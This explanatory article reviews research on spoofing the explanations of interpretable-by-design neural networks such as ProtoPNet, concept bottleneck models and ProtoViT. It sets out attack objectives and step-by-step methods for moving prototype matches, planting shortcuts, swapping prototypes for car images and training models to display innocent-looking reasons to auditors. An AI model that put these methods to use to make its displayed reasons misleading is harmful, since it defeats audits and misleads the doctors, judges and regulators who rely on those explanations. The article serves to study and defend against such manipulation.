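# Spoofing the explanations of interpretable-by-design AI models

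## What self-explaining models promise and how an explanation can be spoofed

Most current AI models are neural networks, which compute answers through long chains of arithmetic, using adjustable numbers called parameters that are learned from examples. A network can grade knee X-rays accurately without giving a usable explanation of why it graded one knee as severe and the next as mild. Doctors, judges and regulators who depend on such answers often want that explanation. Some researchers leave the network unchanged and use a separate method to estimate what mattered after it has answered, which produces a post-hoc explanation. Others change the network so that it computes the answer from something a person can read, such as resemblance to stored training pictures or scores for named concepts. These networks are called self-explaining models, though much of the literature calls them interpretable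 by design, or inherently or intrinsically interpretable.

Spoofing an explanation means making a model's displayed reasons misleading while the model performs about as well as before. For example, a classifier may still name the right bird but display reasons that don't show how it reached that answer. An attacker can also do the reverse, changing the answer while the displayed reasons still look normal. Researchers have done both with self-explaining models, even though many people expected these models to be harder to manipulate than ordinary ones.

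### The case for building the reasons in

The best-known argument for self-explaining models is in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018). Rudin points out that a post-hoc explanation is usually a second model that approximates the first. The approximation cannot be perfect, because a perfect copy would make the original model unnecessary. The explanation is therefore wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases.

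Even an explanation that agrees with a model's outputs may misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its outputs, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a fitted model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not use it.

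Rudin's alternative is a model simple enough to be its own explanation. One such model uses three if-then rules to predict arrest within two years from a person's age, sex and number of past offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it does about as well as COMPAS. Models like this "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". Rudin extends the point to image recognition with a network that compares parts of a photograph to stored examples, and whose explanations "are the actual computations of the model".

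The argument covers two very different examples. Anyone can check the inputs to the rule list, such as an age. The image network becomes readable only after an ordinary neural network has turned the photograph into numbers that nobody can read. Rudin does allow for a spectrum, from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. The argument is about accuracy of description, not attacks, and it does not rule out that someone could train the model, or choose its input, so that the readable part misleads.

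Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, describe a general consensus that built-in interpretability makes machine learning safer, and set out to test it. One version of this view is that an attacker has to both cause a false answer and make the explanation match it. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) presents that hypothesis for models that read ballots, but its self-explaining model proved as vulnerable as the ordinary ones when measured by accuracy alone.

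### The common form

Baniecki and Biecek write the main families in one notation, which makes it easier to see where the readable part sits:

input → encoder → explained layer → output layer → answer

The encoder is a large neural network that turns the input into internal numbers. The explained layer turns those numbers into scores that the model can display. A simple output layer, often a weighted sum, turns the scores into an answer.

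| Family | Explained layer | What the reader sees | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype networks | similarity of input patches to stored prototypes | pairs of image patches with a score | weighted sum for each class |
| Concept bottleneck models | a score for each named concept | a list of concepts with scores | linear layer or small network |
| Attention models | a share of attention for each token | highlighted words | linear layer over the weighted sum of tokens |

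*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known prototype network, which was built to tell 200 bird species apart. Its encoder turns a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of numbers at each position. The model has ten prototypes per species. It compares each prototype with every position, keeps the best match score, and takes a weighted sum of these scores for each species. In the worked example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Prototypes begin as lists of numbers with no picture attached. A training step called prototype projection replaces each one with the nearest representation of a real training patch, which gives the reader a picture to look at, although the model still makes its comparisons using the numbers.

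In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts that the model uses to reach its answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that scores ten clinical features of a knee X-ray, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then computes the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct its score and see how the severity grade changes. A heat map made to explain an already trained network doesn't allow this kind of correction.

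Attention models handle text, which they split into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the simplest version described in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), the model gives every token a weight, and the weights sum to one. The model adds up the token representations in those proportions, and a linear layer produces the answer from the result. The weights reveal less about the answer than what the other families display. Given the output layer, concept scores or prototype similarities determine the answer completely, but attention weights do not, because the answer also depends on the token representations, which are not shown. Whether attention models count as self-explaining is disputed, but they are included here because people have read the weights as built-in reasons. Models that select an excerpt of the text, called a rationale,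 and answer from it fit the scheme more loosely, with the excerpt as the readable intermediate step.

In all of these models, the explanation is the computation only for the last step, and in attention models for only part of that step. How the encoder computes the scores is as opaque as in any other network.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports how the model reached its answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating the two and use a hypothetical example to show how easily they are confused. Suppose a text classifier highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany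 correct answers. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier works. The system would still count as a success in a study that measured only whether users made better decisions.

The two authors suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with reasons attached and assumes the model used those reasons. They also say that inherent interpretability is a claim until someone has tested it, and that the explanations of self-explaining models need the same tests as post-hoc ones. Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness.

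How to test faithfulness is less settled. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail in some cases, so they prefer measuring degrees of faithfulness to judging a method either faithful or unfaithful. Their caution applies to spoofing experiments, most of which are counterexamples. These show that a displayed explanation can fail to match the model's computation, but not how often this happens when nobody is trying to cause it. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem, since the available measures rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

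### How a display can mislead

Even an explanation that faithfully describes the model's computation can be wrong about the input. Suppose a model gives "bone spur" a high score on a knee X-ray that shows no bone spur. The output layer does use that score, so the explanation is faithful, but it is wrong about the knee. Koh and colleagues note that overwriting a concept shows how the answer depends on the predicted concept, and that this is meaningful only to the extent that predicted concepts match real ones. They check the match on held-out data, where their bird models get about 3% of concepts wrong. That average is a poor guide to an input that someone has picked or altered to be an exception. A reader who has the input could in principle catch the error, but only if they know what a bone spur looks like, and the model may be in use because nobody with that knowledge is available.

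A display can also leave out part of the computation. For example, a classifier that predicts occupations from biographies can use the word "she" while giving it almost no attention. Pruthi and colleagues point out that attention usually applies to representations that already contain information from neighbouring words, so the weight can fall on a harmless word whose representation includes the gender. The explanation is then unfaithful, but the highlights alone won't reveal this. An auditor has to test the model, for instance by replacing "she" with "he" and checking whether the prediction changes.

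Finally, an accurate display can mean something other than what the reader supposes. A prototype network shows a patch of the new photograph beside a patch from training, with a high similarity score. The reader sees two beaks and concludes that the model matched beaks. But the model measured the closeness between two lists of internal numbers, which may reflect colour, background or something with no name. Baniecki and Biecek stress that patches which look alike to people need not be similar for the model. They blame visual confirmation bias for hiding this difference, since readers don't question the match when the patches happen to look alike. Their bird classifier that works from pictures of cars exposes the difference, because the patches no longer look alike. Named concepts have a similar problem called leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about the answer beyond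 what its name means. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the output layer then relies on the leaked information instead of the concepts.

### Who can spoof, and with what access

The attacker who needs the least control over the model slightly changes the pixels of one input photograph and leaves the model as it is. The efficient methods need white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the parameters, because the attacker must calculate how each pixel affects the explanation. Baniecki and Biecek assume this access in their experiments, partly because a researcher probing for weaknesses already has it.

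An attacker who can tamper with training has more lasting power. They can add altered examples to the training data or interfere with the training run to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. On every other input, the model and its explanations look normal.

The developer has all of this access and also chooses the training objective, so they can add a term that rewards innocent-looking explanations. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) gives the example of insurers, who would gain from a system that uses an applicant's health information where the law forbids it and omits it from the explanations that authorities request. Pruthi and colleagues point out that a company that has to justify its model to regulators by showing attention weights could train those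 weights to look reassuring. The problem is older with post-hoc explanations. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that such explanations leave the provider enough freedom to pick ones that nobody can contest. The developer of a self-explaining model can still shape its explanations by shaping the model itself, although making the reasons part of the model seemed to take that freedom away.

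The attacker who matters most for audits is the developer who trains a model to give innocent-looking explanations, because an audit is meant to check the developer. An auditor can largely prevent pixel tampering by using fresh photographs, and a backdoor misleads only on inputs that contain its trigger. A model trained to look innocent can mislead on the auditor's own unaltered inputs, and its accuracy may not reveal the deception. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that even if attention weights are informative in an ordinarily trained model, interpreting them depends on knowing the training objective. An auditor would therefore need a trustworthy record of the training as well as the finished model.

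Rudin suggested a rule that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. Such a rule would give vendors a commercial reason to make models that pass for interpretable.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

The idea of attacking an explanation and leaving the answer alone began with post-hoc methods. Earlier work had shown that tiny changes to an image could flip a network's answer. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the answer fixed and went after the heat map that was supposed to explain it. Their statement of the task carries over to self-explaining models almost unchanged. Write x for the input, δ for the change to it, E for the displayed explanation and D for some measure of how far apart two explanations are. The attacker looks for the δ that will

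maximise D( E(x), E(x + δ) )

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, and class(x + δ) = class(x).

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel. When ε is small, the two images look the same to a person. An attacker who wants a particular false explanation can instead minimise the distance between E(x + δ) and that explanation.

The usual way to search for δ is projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the standard tool for attacks on classification. For explanations, it works as follows.

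1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Calculate for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would increase D. These slopes together are the gradient.
3. Move every pixel one small step in the direction that increases D.
4. If a pixel has strayed further than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

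The method's name includes "descent" because the textbook version minimizes the negative of the goal. Ghorbani and colleagues took 300 such steps per image. Among the images produced along the way that still received the original class, they kept the one whose explanation had changed most. Another way to preserve the class is to add a penalty that grows as the model becomes less certain of it.

In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) used the penalty to apply the attack to self-explaining models. They could alter a handwritten 9 so that its concept scores nearly matched those of a 2, while the model still classified it as a 9. The models' designers had tried to keep the weights on the concepts stable under small changes to the input, but had imposed no similar constraint on the network that extracts the concepts, and the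 attack exploited this. The attack's budget was 0.3, which is almost a third of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for such digits, so a person could well notice the change.

The search can succeed because ProtoPNet's output layer condenses 2,000 similarity scores into one species out of 200, so many combinations of scores lead to the same answer. The reverse attack, which changes the prediction while keeping the explanation similar, is more constrained. An online guide to evaluating explanations from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists it as the second main type of attack. In a prototype or concept model, if every score stayed the same, the answer would too. The attacker therefore has to exploit a display that is less detailed than the scores, for instance one that shows only the top few matches, or a rectangle on the image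 instead of the numbers.

The template also covers a developer who changes the model's parameters instead of an input's pixels. The developer searches for parameters that make the displayed reasons look innocent across all inputs while keeping accuracy roughly the same. The bound ε does not apply to these changes.

Adversarial training uses projected gradient descent as a defence. At each training step, the developer searches for the most harmful perturbation within ε, then adjusts the parameters so that the model does well on the perturbed input. The developer wants parameters θ that minimise the average over the training data of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all permitted perturbations δ, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

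The results of adversarial training vary considerably with the task. The networks of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 89% accuracy under attack on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still ranks adversarial training as the most effective defence in practice, although it requires more computation and reduces accuracy somewhat on clean inputs. Its standard form protects the model's answer, but someone who attacks explanations wants the answer to stay the same. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose training against perturbations that target the explanation. That may help against outsiders who alter images, but it relies on a developer who wants the explanations to be right.

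## ProtoPNet: moving a prototype match to the wrong part of an image

The first attacks on the explanations of prototype models used handwritten digits. In 2019 Zheng and colleagues attacked two models, the self-explaining neural network (SENN) and PrototypeDL. In SENN, one network scores 12 learned concepts, another computes a weight for each concept, and the model adds up the weighted scores. PrototypeDL, a forerunner of ProtoPNet, compares whole images rather than patches with 15 stored prototypes.

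For SENN, the attacker picks a target image x_t of a different digit and looks for an altered image x* that will

minimise ‖h(x*) − h(x_t)‖ + λ L(x*)

Here h is the list of concept scores, L grows as the model becomes less confident in the original digit, and λ balances the two aims. This objective produced the altered 9 whose concept scores nearly matched those of a 2. Across the test set, altered images that kept their class typically ended up closer in concept scores to some image of a different digit than ordinary images are to their nearest neighbour of the same digit. The comparison favoured the model, since the researchers tried only 100 random targets for the altered images but searched all pairs of ordinary ones. The weights hardly changed, which surprised the researchers, because they had expected the second network to respond as it would to a 2.

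PrototypeDL has fixed weights, so it passes the stability test of SENN's designers trivially. The attack goes after the distances to the prototypes instead. It looks for the x* that will

maximise D(x*) − λ R(x*) − ξ L(x*) − α ‖h(x*)‖

D is the average distance to the prototypes of the correct digit, R is the average distance to all the others, and h is now the list of 15 distances. The last term discourages solutions in which every distance grows. With a budget of ε = 0.3, the attack changed the prototype nearest to a handwritten 2 from a 2, at a distance of 0.23, to a 0, at 0.94. The two prototypes of a 2 were then at 1.29 and 1.12. PrototypeDL still classified the image as a 2, which is possible because its output layer weighs all 15 distances, not just the nearest.

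The attack sometimes fails. In Zheng and colleagues' table of five digits, the altered 7 still had a 7 as its nearest prototype. Across the whole test set, though, the attack gave distances to the correct digit and to the closest wrong digit almost the same distribution. The term ξL penalises a change of class but does not prevent it, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how many PrototypeDL images kept their class. One could also object that a budget of 0.3 changes the digit enough to justify a different explanation, but this objection is much weaker for ProtoPNet, where attacks have succeeded with about a tenth of that budget.

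### How ProtoPNet scores a match

The attack depends on how ProtoPNet scores the match between a prototype and each of the 49 positions in the encoder's grid. Both are lists of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, all between 0 and 1. The model computes d, the squared distance between the two lists, and converts it into a similarity score:

log((d + 1)/(d + ε₀))

The tiny constant ε₀ prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the perturbation budget. The model then keeps only the highest of the 49 scores (max-pooling). In the output layer, a species' own prototypes start with a weight of 1 and other species' prototypes start with −0.5. A later training stage pushes the negative weights towards zero. To display the match, the model enlarges the map of 49 scores to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest-scoring region.

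A score of 4 corresponds to a d of about 0.019, because e⁴ is about 54.6 and (d + 1)/d must equal that if we ignore ε₀. Chen and colleagues use the squared distance, so the distance itself is about 0.14. Two lists of 128 numbers are that far apart if each number differs by about 0.012. The sparrow's score of 3.954 against the head of its own species corresponds to a d of about 0.020, and its score of 1.447 against the Brewer's sparrow to a d of about 0.31. The encoder's numbers therefore differ only modestly between an excellent match and a poor one.

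Max-pooling matters even more, because it gives the output layer the best score for each prototype but not the position it came from. If a prototype of a head matches the bird's stomach as well as it used to match the head, the output layer receives the same number and the answer cannot change. The position appears only in the display. The training data does not tie a prototype to a body part either, because Chen and colleagues trained the network on species labels alone. Their training pushes at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the bird's own species, and all its patches away from the prototypes of other species.

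Prototype projection makes the prototype half of the display exact, because the model uses the representation of an actual training patch. Chen and colleagues also prove that if projection moves the prototypes only a little, it leaves confident correct answers unchanged. Baniecki and Biecek exploit this same step to substitute other pictures. Projection does not guarantee which parts of a new photograph will have representations close to the prototype.

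### A head on the stomach

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) begin *This Looks Like That... Does it?* by noting that the display makes sense only if the reader assumes ProtoPNet rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They built one experiment to challenge each direction of that assumption.

In the first, ProtoPNet has correctly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head, and the attacker wants the same prototype to match somewhere absurd, such as the stomach. The attacker looks for the noise that will

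maximise (average score at the new positions) − (average score at the old positions)

while changing no pixel by more than 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. Hoffmann and colleagues ran projected gradient descent for 40 steps of 2/255 and put noise only on the patches that affect the two scores. The objective contains no term for the species. It hardly needs one, given what max-pooling throws away. They restricted the evaluation to photographs that the model classified correctly both before and after the attack.

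To a person the altered photographs look the same as the originals. In one of the published examples, the head prototype scores even higher on the stomach than it had on the head. Scores on the altered images reached remarkably high values, where 4 or more already counts as very high. (Hoffmann and colleagues write the similarity formula with the plain distance instead of the squared one, so for them a score of 4 means a distance of about 0.019.)

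They then measured the success rate on 200 correctly classified test photographs for two standard encoders. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. However, the criterion was lenient. An attack counted as a success if any one of a photograph's five best-matching prototypes ended up scoring higher at a new position than at its old one. The new position could be any other patch, so some of the moves may have been short, and the other four matches could have stayed where they were. The rates therefore overstate how often a reader would see a thoroughly absurd explanation, but they are still good evidence that the position of a match is easy to control.

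As a defence, Hoffmann and colleagues tried adversarial training with a fast, one-step version of the usual attack. They had no strong reason to expect it to work, because the model's answer was never wrong in this experiment. It helped a good deal but had a major drawback.

| Encoder | Training | Accuracy on clean photographs | Accuracy when an attacker targets the answer | Photographs with a moved match |
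|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | standard | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | standard | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

The defended networks lose about a quarter of their correct answers, and an attacker can still move a match in roughly one photograph out of three. The zeros in the table show that an attacker with the same budget can make the undefended networks get every photograph wrong, so their answers are as fragile as their explanations.

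More recent work suggests that adversarial training may not inherently reduce performance on clean inputs. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) studied AudioProtoPNet, which identifies birds from spectrograms, pictures of how the frequencies in a recording change over time. They attacked the prototypes directly and measured their robustness. At a budget of 0.1, adversarial training raised the average robustness score from 0.27 to 0.65. It also improved performance on clean recordings by up to 10.5% in relative terms across the networks they tested. As in the earlier experiment, the training targeted the model's answer, not its explanation.

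There are two plausible reasons for the difference. Heinrich and colleagues used a newer form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's own parameters, and they note that the earlier losses came from the one-step method. Their test recordings also differed from their training recordings. The network was trained on recordings focused on particular birds, then tested on whole soundscapes from unattended microphones, and training on perturbed inputs may have prepared it for that change. Bird photographs for training and testing usually come from the same collection, so the gain might not carry over to them. Running the newer method on the original ProtoPNet experiment would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have done so.

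*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* takes another approach, limiting how much the encoder can amplify a change in the pixels. Its experiments measure whether an attack changes the model's answers, but not whether it changes the explanations.

### Compression artefacts as a hidden reason

Hoffmann and colleagues' second experiment involves no attacker, which makes it more worrying in practice. They picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved their photographs as heavily compressed JPEGs, at 20% quality. Compression leaves marks that people barely notice. A data set could acquire such marks by accident, for example if the photographs of different classes came from different sources.

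The researchers trained ProtoPNets on the mixed collection. The ResNet-18 version reached 80.19% accuracy on test photographs with the same compression as in training, but only 44.75% on the same photographs without the added compression. Accuracy fell from 82.14% to 46.12% with ResNet-34, and from 81.08% to 49.60% with VGG-19, a third standard encoder.

These averages understate the effect because the photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests. The whole drop in accuracy came from the species with compressed photographs. If the two halves contain about the same number of photographs, accuracy on the compressed half fell by roughly 70 percentage points. The networks had evidently learned to use compression marks to narrow the choice to half of the species.

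The explanations did not show this. On a compressed photograph, ProtoPNet displayed a patch of the bird next to a similar-looking patch from training, with a high score. When the researchers removed the compression, the score of that same match dropped sharply, although a person would see the same bird. The highest-ranked prototypes also often differed between the compressed and clean versions. A reader who saw only the compressed photograph would have concluded that the network recognised the bird by its plumage.

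Yet the display was accurate. The encoder produced similar numbers for the two patches, partly because of the compression. An auditor could have caught the problem with a simple test, compressing and decompressing photographs and checking whether accuracy changed, but only if they had thought of compression.

To remove the shortcut, Hoffmann and colleagues retrained the networks and gave every training image the same 50% chance of compression, so that compression marks no longer indicated the species. ResNet-18 then scored 74.70% on the partly compressed test set and 76.32% on the original one, ResNet-34 scored 76.58% and 77.70%, and VGG-19 scored 74.59% and 76.30%. ResNet-18 had reached 75.75% when trained on the ordinary photographs, so for that encoder the retraining removed only the accuracy that the compression marks had added. The similarity scores also became much less erratic, though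 the problem did not disappear. This method works only for a shortcut that the developer already suspects.

Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute the general usefulness of prototype explanations, and they describe their paper as "a call for caution". They accept that neural networks were already known to be vulnerable to adversarial noise and compression. Their concern is where people will use these models. Anyone can tell a stomach from a head, but a user looking at a medical scan may be relying on the network to learn which patterns matter, and could not spot a wrong match in the same way.

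### Measuring whether a prototype keeps its meaning

Both experiments start from examples in which the explanation of the unaltered photograph looks sensible. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, checked how often that is true. They used bird photographs in which annotators had marked 15 body parts, such as the back, breast and eye, and defined two scores.

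The consistency score is the share of prototypes that refer to the same body part from one photograph to the next. A prototype counts as consistent if the same body part falls inside a 72-by-72-pixel box around its best match in at least 80% of the test photographs of its species.

The stability score is the average share of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts before and after the researchers add noise to the image. Their main results use random noise, and they report that adversarial noise gives results consistent with these.

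ProtoPNet with ResNet-34 had a consistency score of 15.1% and a stability score of 53.8%. So about 85% of its prototypes did not reliably correspond to any body part, even in unaltered photographs. Across five encoders, its consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6%. ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, scored 10.0% for consistency and 21.6% for stability with ResNet-34, while TesNet, a later relative of ProtoPNet, scored 53.3% and 65.4%. The stability test is strict, since a small movement of the box can add or lose a part, but this does not explain the low consistency scores. An attack that moves a "head" prototype to the stomach seems less dramatic if most prototypes did not consistently match one body part before the attack.

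Huang and colleagues also found ways to improve the scores. One addition makes the last layer of the encoder preserve the spatial pattern of an early layer, which still follows the layout of the photograph. Another makes each prototype count only towards its own species. Under the original training, a prototype for the wing of a chipping sparrow had to match that wing but not the almost identical wing of a field sparrow, which pushed it towards odd features. With both additions and some other changes to the training, the ResNet-34 model scored 70.6% for consistency and 72.1% for stability. Its accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet and 82.3% for an ordinary network without prototypes. Prototypes can therefore be made to behave better on ordinary photographs without losing accuracy, whereas the adversarial training of 2021 reduced it.

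Later designers have adopted these scores as a standard. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports stability gains of 11% to 23.7% over earlier networks with four encoders, though the comparison uses a basic version of Huang and colleagues' model that lacks the two additions. *Tell me why* (2025), which builds a prototype model on large pretrained vision networks, adapts both scores to another set of bird images with precise part annotations. It also measures what fraction of the total prediction the displayed prototypes account for, which is useful because a display of the top few matches can be stable and still omit most of what determined the answer.

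High scores on these tests do not rule out a spoof, because the tests measure only where a match falls. A prototype that responded to compression marks on every bird's head would still be perfectly consistent.

### When the box is in the wrong place

The box can also mislead because the numbers at one position in the 7 by 7 map can depend on pixels far outside the box. The encoder's layers mix information from neighbouring areas, but ProtoPNet draws the box by enlarging the map, as if each position described only its own part of the photograph.

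Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured this with an attack that takes the best-matching prototype and alters only the pixels outside its box to lower its score. If the box showed what the model had used, the attack would have no effect. In ProtoPNet with ResNet-34, the score fell by 23.7% on average. The box's location changed by an average of 24.0%, on a scale where 0% means that the old and new boxes coincide and 100% means that they don't overlap. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%, although the attack did not target the model's answer. The total budget was 0.4, which is large if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so these figures show how much the surroundings can affect a match, not what an attacker could achieve unnoticed.

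Their repair passes each training photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the box blanked out, and penalises any difference between the two maps of similarity scores. They also blank out or scramble random rectangles in half of the training images. Together, these changes cut the drop in score from 23.7% to 1.7% and the location change from 24.0% to 8.5%. Clean accuracy stayed at 76.5%, and training took about 40% longer. The random rectangles alone cut the drop in score to 5.0% and raised clean accuracy to 78.6%.

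Other designs benefited less. The location change in ProtoPool, a network in which species share prototypes, fell only from 31.8% to 30.0%. ProtoTree's accuracy fell by about ten points at the strongest setting, though a milder one avoided the loss. The repair also would not necessarily stop the head-on-stomach attack, because that attacker can alter the pixels inside the patch that the box will mark.

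### Prototypes for text

In text classifiers, a prototype represents a type of document, and the display shows the training examples closest to it. *Robust Text Classification* (Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such models resist attacks that swap words or introduce misspellings. These attacks are designed to change the answer, not the explanation, so they test the claim that prototypes make a model more robust in general.

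With the best training settings, prototypes made models more resistant to attack. An attack that replaces words with synonyms changed the answer of BERT, a widely used language model, on 99.9% of film reviews, and on 79.8% when BERT had a prototype layer. For encyclopedia entries, the rate fell from 61.3% to 41.0%. The advantage depended heavily on the settings. In tests with ready-made altered texts, prototype models did better than plain ones in 93.7% of comparisons at their best settings, but in only 31.2% when the researchers averaged over all settings. Tight clustering of examples around their prototypes, which designers use to make prototypes easier to interpret, was one of the settings that made models less resistant.

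The published examples show that an attack can change the explanation with or without changing the answer. One entry describes a person, Saint Eigrad. After an attack changed "saint" to "street", the model classified the entry as a place, and its two most important prototypes changed from types of person to types of place. The explanation matched the wrong answer, so a reader could have seen what went wrong. In an entry about the professor Inta Ezergailis, the attack changed the description to "poet and scholar". The model still gave the right category, but its second most important prototype changed from one for people to one for creative works. This is a mild case, since the new wording does suggest literature. Sourati and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, and they ask others to study explanations under attack.

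*Prototype Transformer* (2026) provides a partial test for a language model built around prototypes. It uses 3,500 pairs of sentences with the same meaning to check that the model's behaviour stays stable when the wording changes, then clamps the prototypes to test whether the stability comes from them. These pairs represent ordinary variation in wording, whereas an attacker would search for a rewording that keeps the output but changes the prototypes, as Hoffmann and colleagues searched for changes to pixels.

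## ProtoViT: classifying birds by comparison with cars

Changing a model's prototypes affects every explanation it gives, rather than the single explanation spoofed by changing a photograph's pixels. Baniecki and Biecek took a network that recognises 200 bird species and replaced its prototypes, which were stored patches of birds, with patches of cars. With the best encoder, the network still named the right species 85.7% of the time.

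The network was ProtoViT, a descendant of ProtoPNet that Ma and colleagues published in 2024. Its encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts a photograph into small squares and computes a list of numbers, called a token, for each. A ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four tokens. The model finds the tokens in a new photograph that match them best and adds up the similarities:

score = Σₖ (pₖ · zₖ) / (‖pₖ‖ ‖zₖ‖)

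Here pₖ is a token of the prototype and zₖ is its match in the photograph. Each term is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A prototype with four tokens can therefore score at most 4. A linear output layer combines the scores of 2,000 prototypes into an answer.

### Swapping the prototypes

The attack exploits prototype projection, which works with any collection of images. The simplest version runs this step on photographs of cars during training. In ProtoViT, a prototype can only match photographs of its own species, so Baniecki and Biecek labelled each car photograph with a random bird species. With the CaiT-XXS-24 encoder, this reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 74.5%. They suggest that such losses may have kept the weakness hidden until then.

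Their better method starts from a network that has already learned to classify birds:

1. Run every car photograph through the bird network's encoder and store the resulting tokens.
2. For each prototype, find the best-matching part of each car photograph and note its score.
3. Choose the car part with the highest score of all, ignoring species labels.
4. Overwrite the prototype with the tokens of that car part.
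5. Retune the output layer to correct for the errors that the swap has introduced.

The new prototypes are the closest available to the old ones, which limits how much the scores change. The simpler attack could search only the cars with the right species label, about one in 200, which probably explains much of its poor result.

Baniecki and Biecek tested three encoders on CUB, the standard collection of bird photographs, and took the cars from the Stanford Cars data set. They also tried a subtler substitution, using 2,044 photographs of 13 bird species not in CUB. They trained each network for 30 passes through the data, ran the attack for ten more, and repeated everything five times. The table shows average accuracy on CUB test photographs.

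| Encoder | Original prototypes | Unseen birds, simple attack | Unseen birds, substitution | Cars, simple attack | Cars, substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.7% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 82.7% | 85.6% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

The smallest encoder, DeiT-Tiny, lost 6.7 percentage points of accuracy with cars, which a careful buyer might notice. CaiT-XXS-24 lost only 1.5 points and did as well with cars as with unseen birds. Ma and colleagues reported 85.8% for the unaltered version, so a buyer who compared the altered model with that figure would find nothing wrong.

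The attacker needs full control of the model, which in practice usually means being its developer. The attack also depends on exploiting a projection step, which some prototype networks, such as PIP-Net, don't have.

### What the cars prove

The altered network's explanations are ridiculous. It identifies a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly by the similarity between the bird's eye and a car headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. It matches black wings to black car doors and a blue bunting to the blue parts of a car. Baniecki and Biecek warn that even these descriptions are guesses about what the network has matched, just as they are when the prototypes are birds.

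Nobody would be fooled by an explanation that compares a bird to a car's headlight, but the car prototypes show that high accuracy is no evidence that prototypes are meaningful for the task. This matters because designers of prototype networks usually report accuracy as a number and support interpretability with a few well-chosen pictures.

Thinking of the prototypes as landmarks helps explain the result. A hiker can work out a position from the distances to enough landmarks, whether they are churches or petrol stations. Similarly, ProtoViT describes each photograph by its similarity to 2,000 prototypes, and the output layer learns which combinations of similarities go with which species. On this view, most of the recognition happens in the encoder. The choice of prototypes still matters somewhat, since the simple attack did not do as well as the better one.

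A defender of prototype networks could reply that the explanation worked, because the network really does compare eyes with headlights, and a sensible person who is shown this will reject the network. I think that's fair for the car version. But the original network gives mostly the same answers using similar numbers, with pictures of birds attached. If we learn little about how the network recognises an auklet from a picture of a headlight, it's hard to see why we would learn much more from a picture of an auklet's eye.

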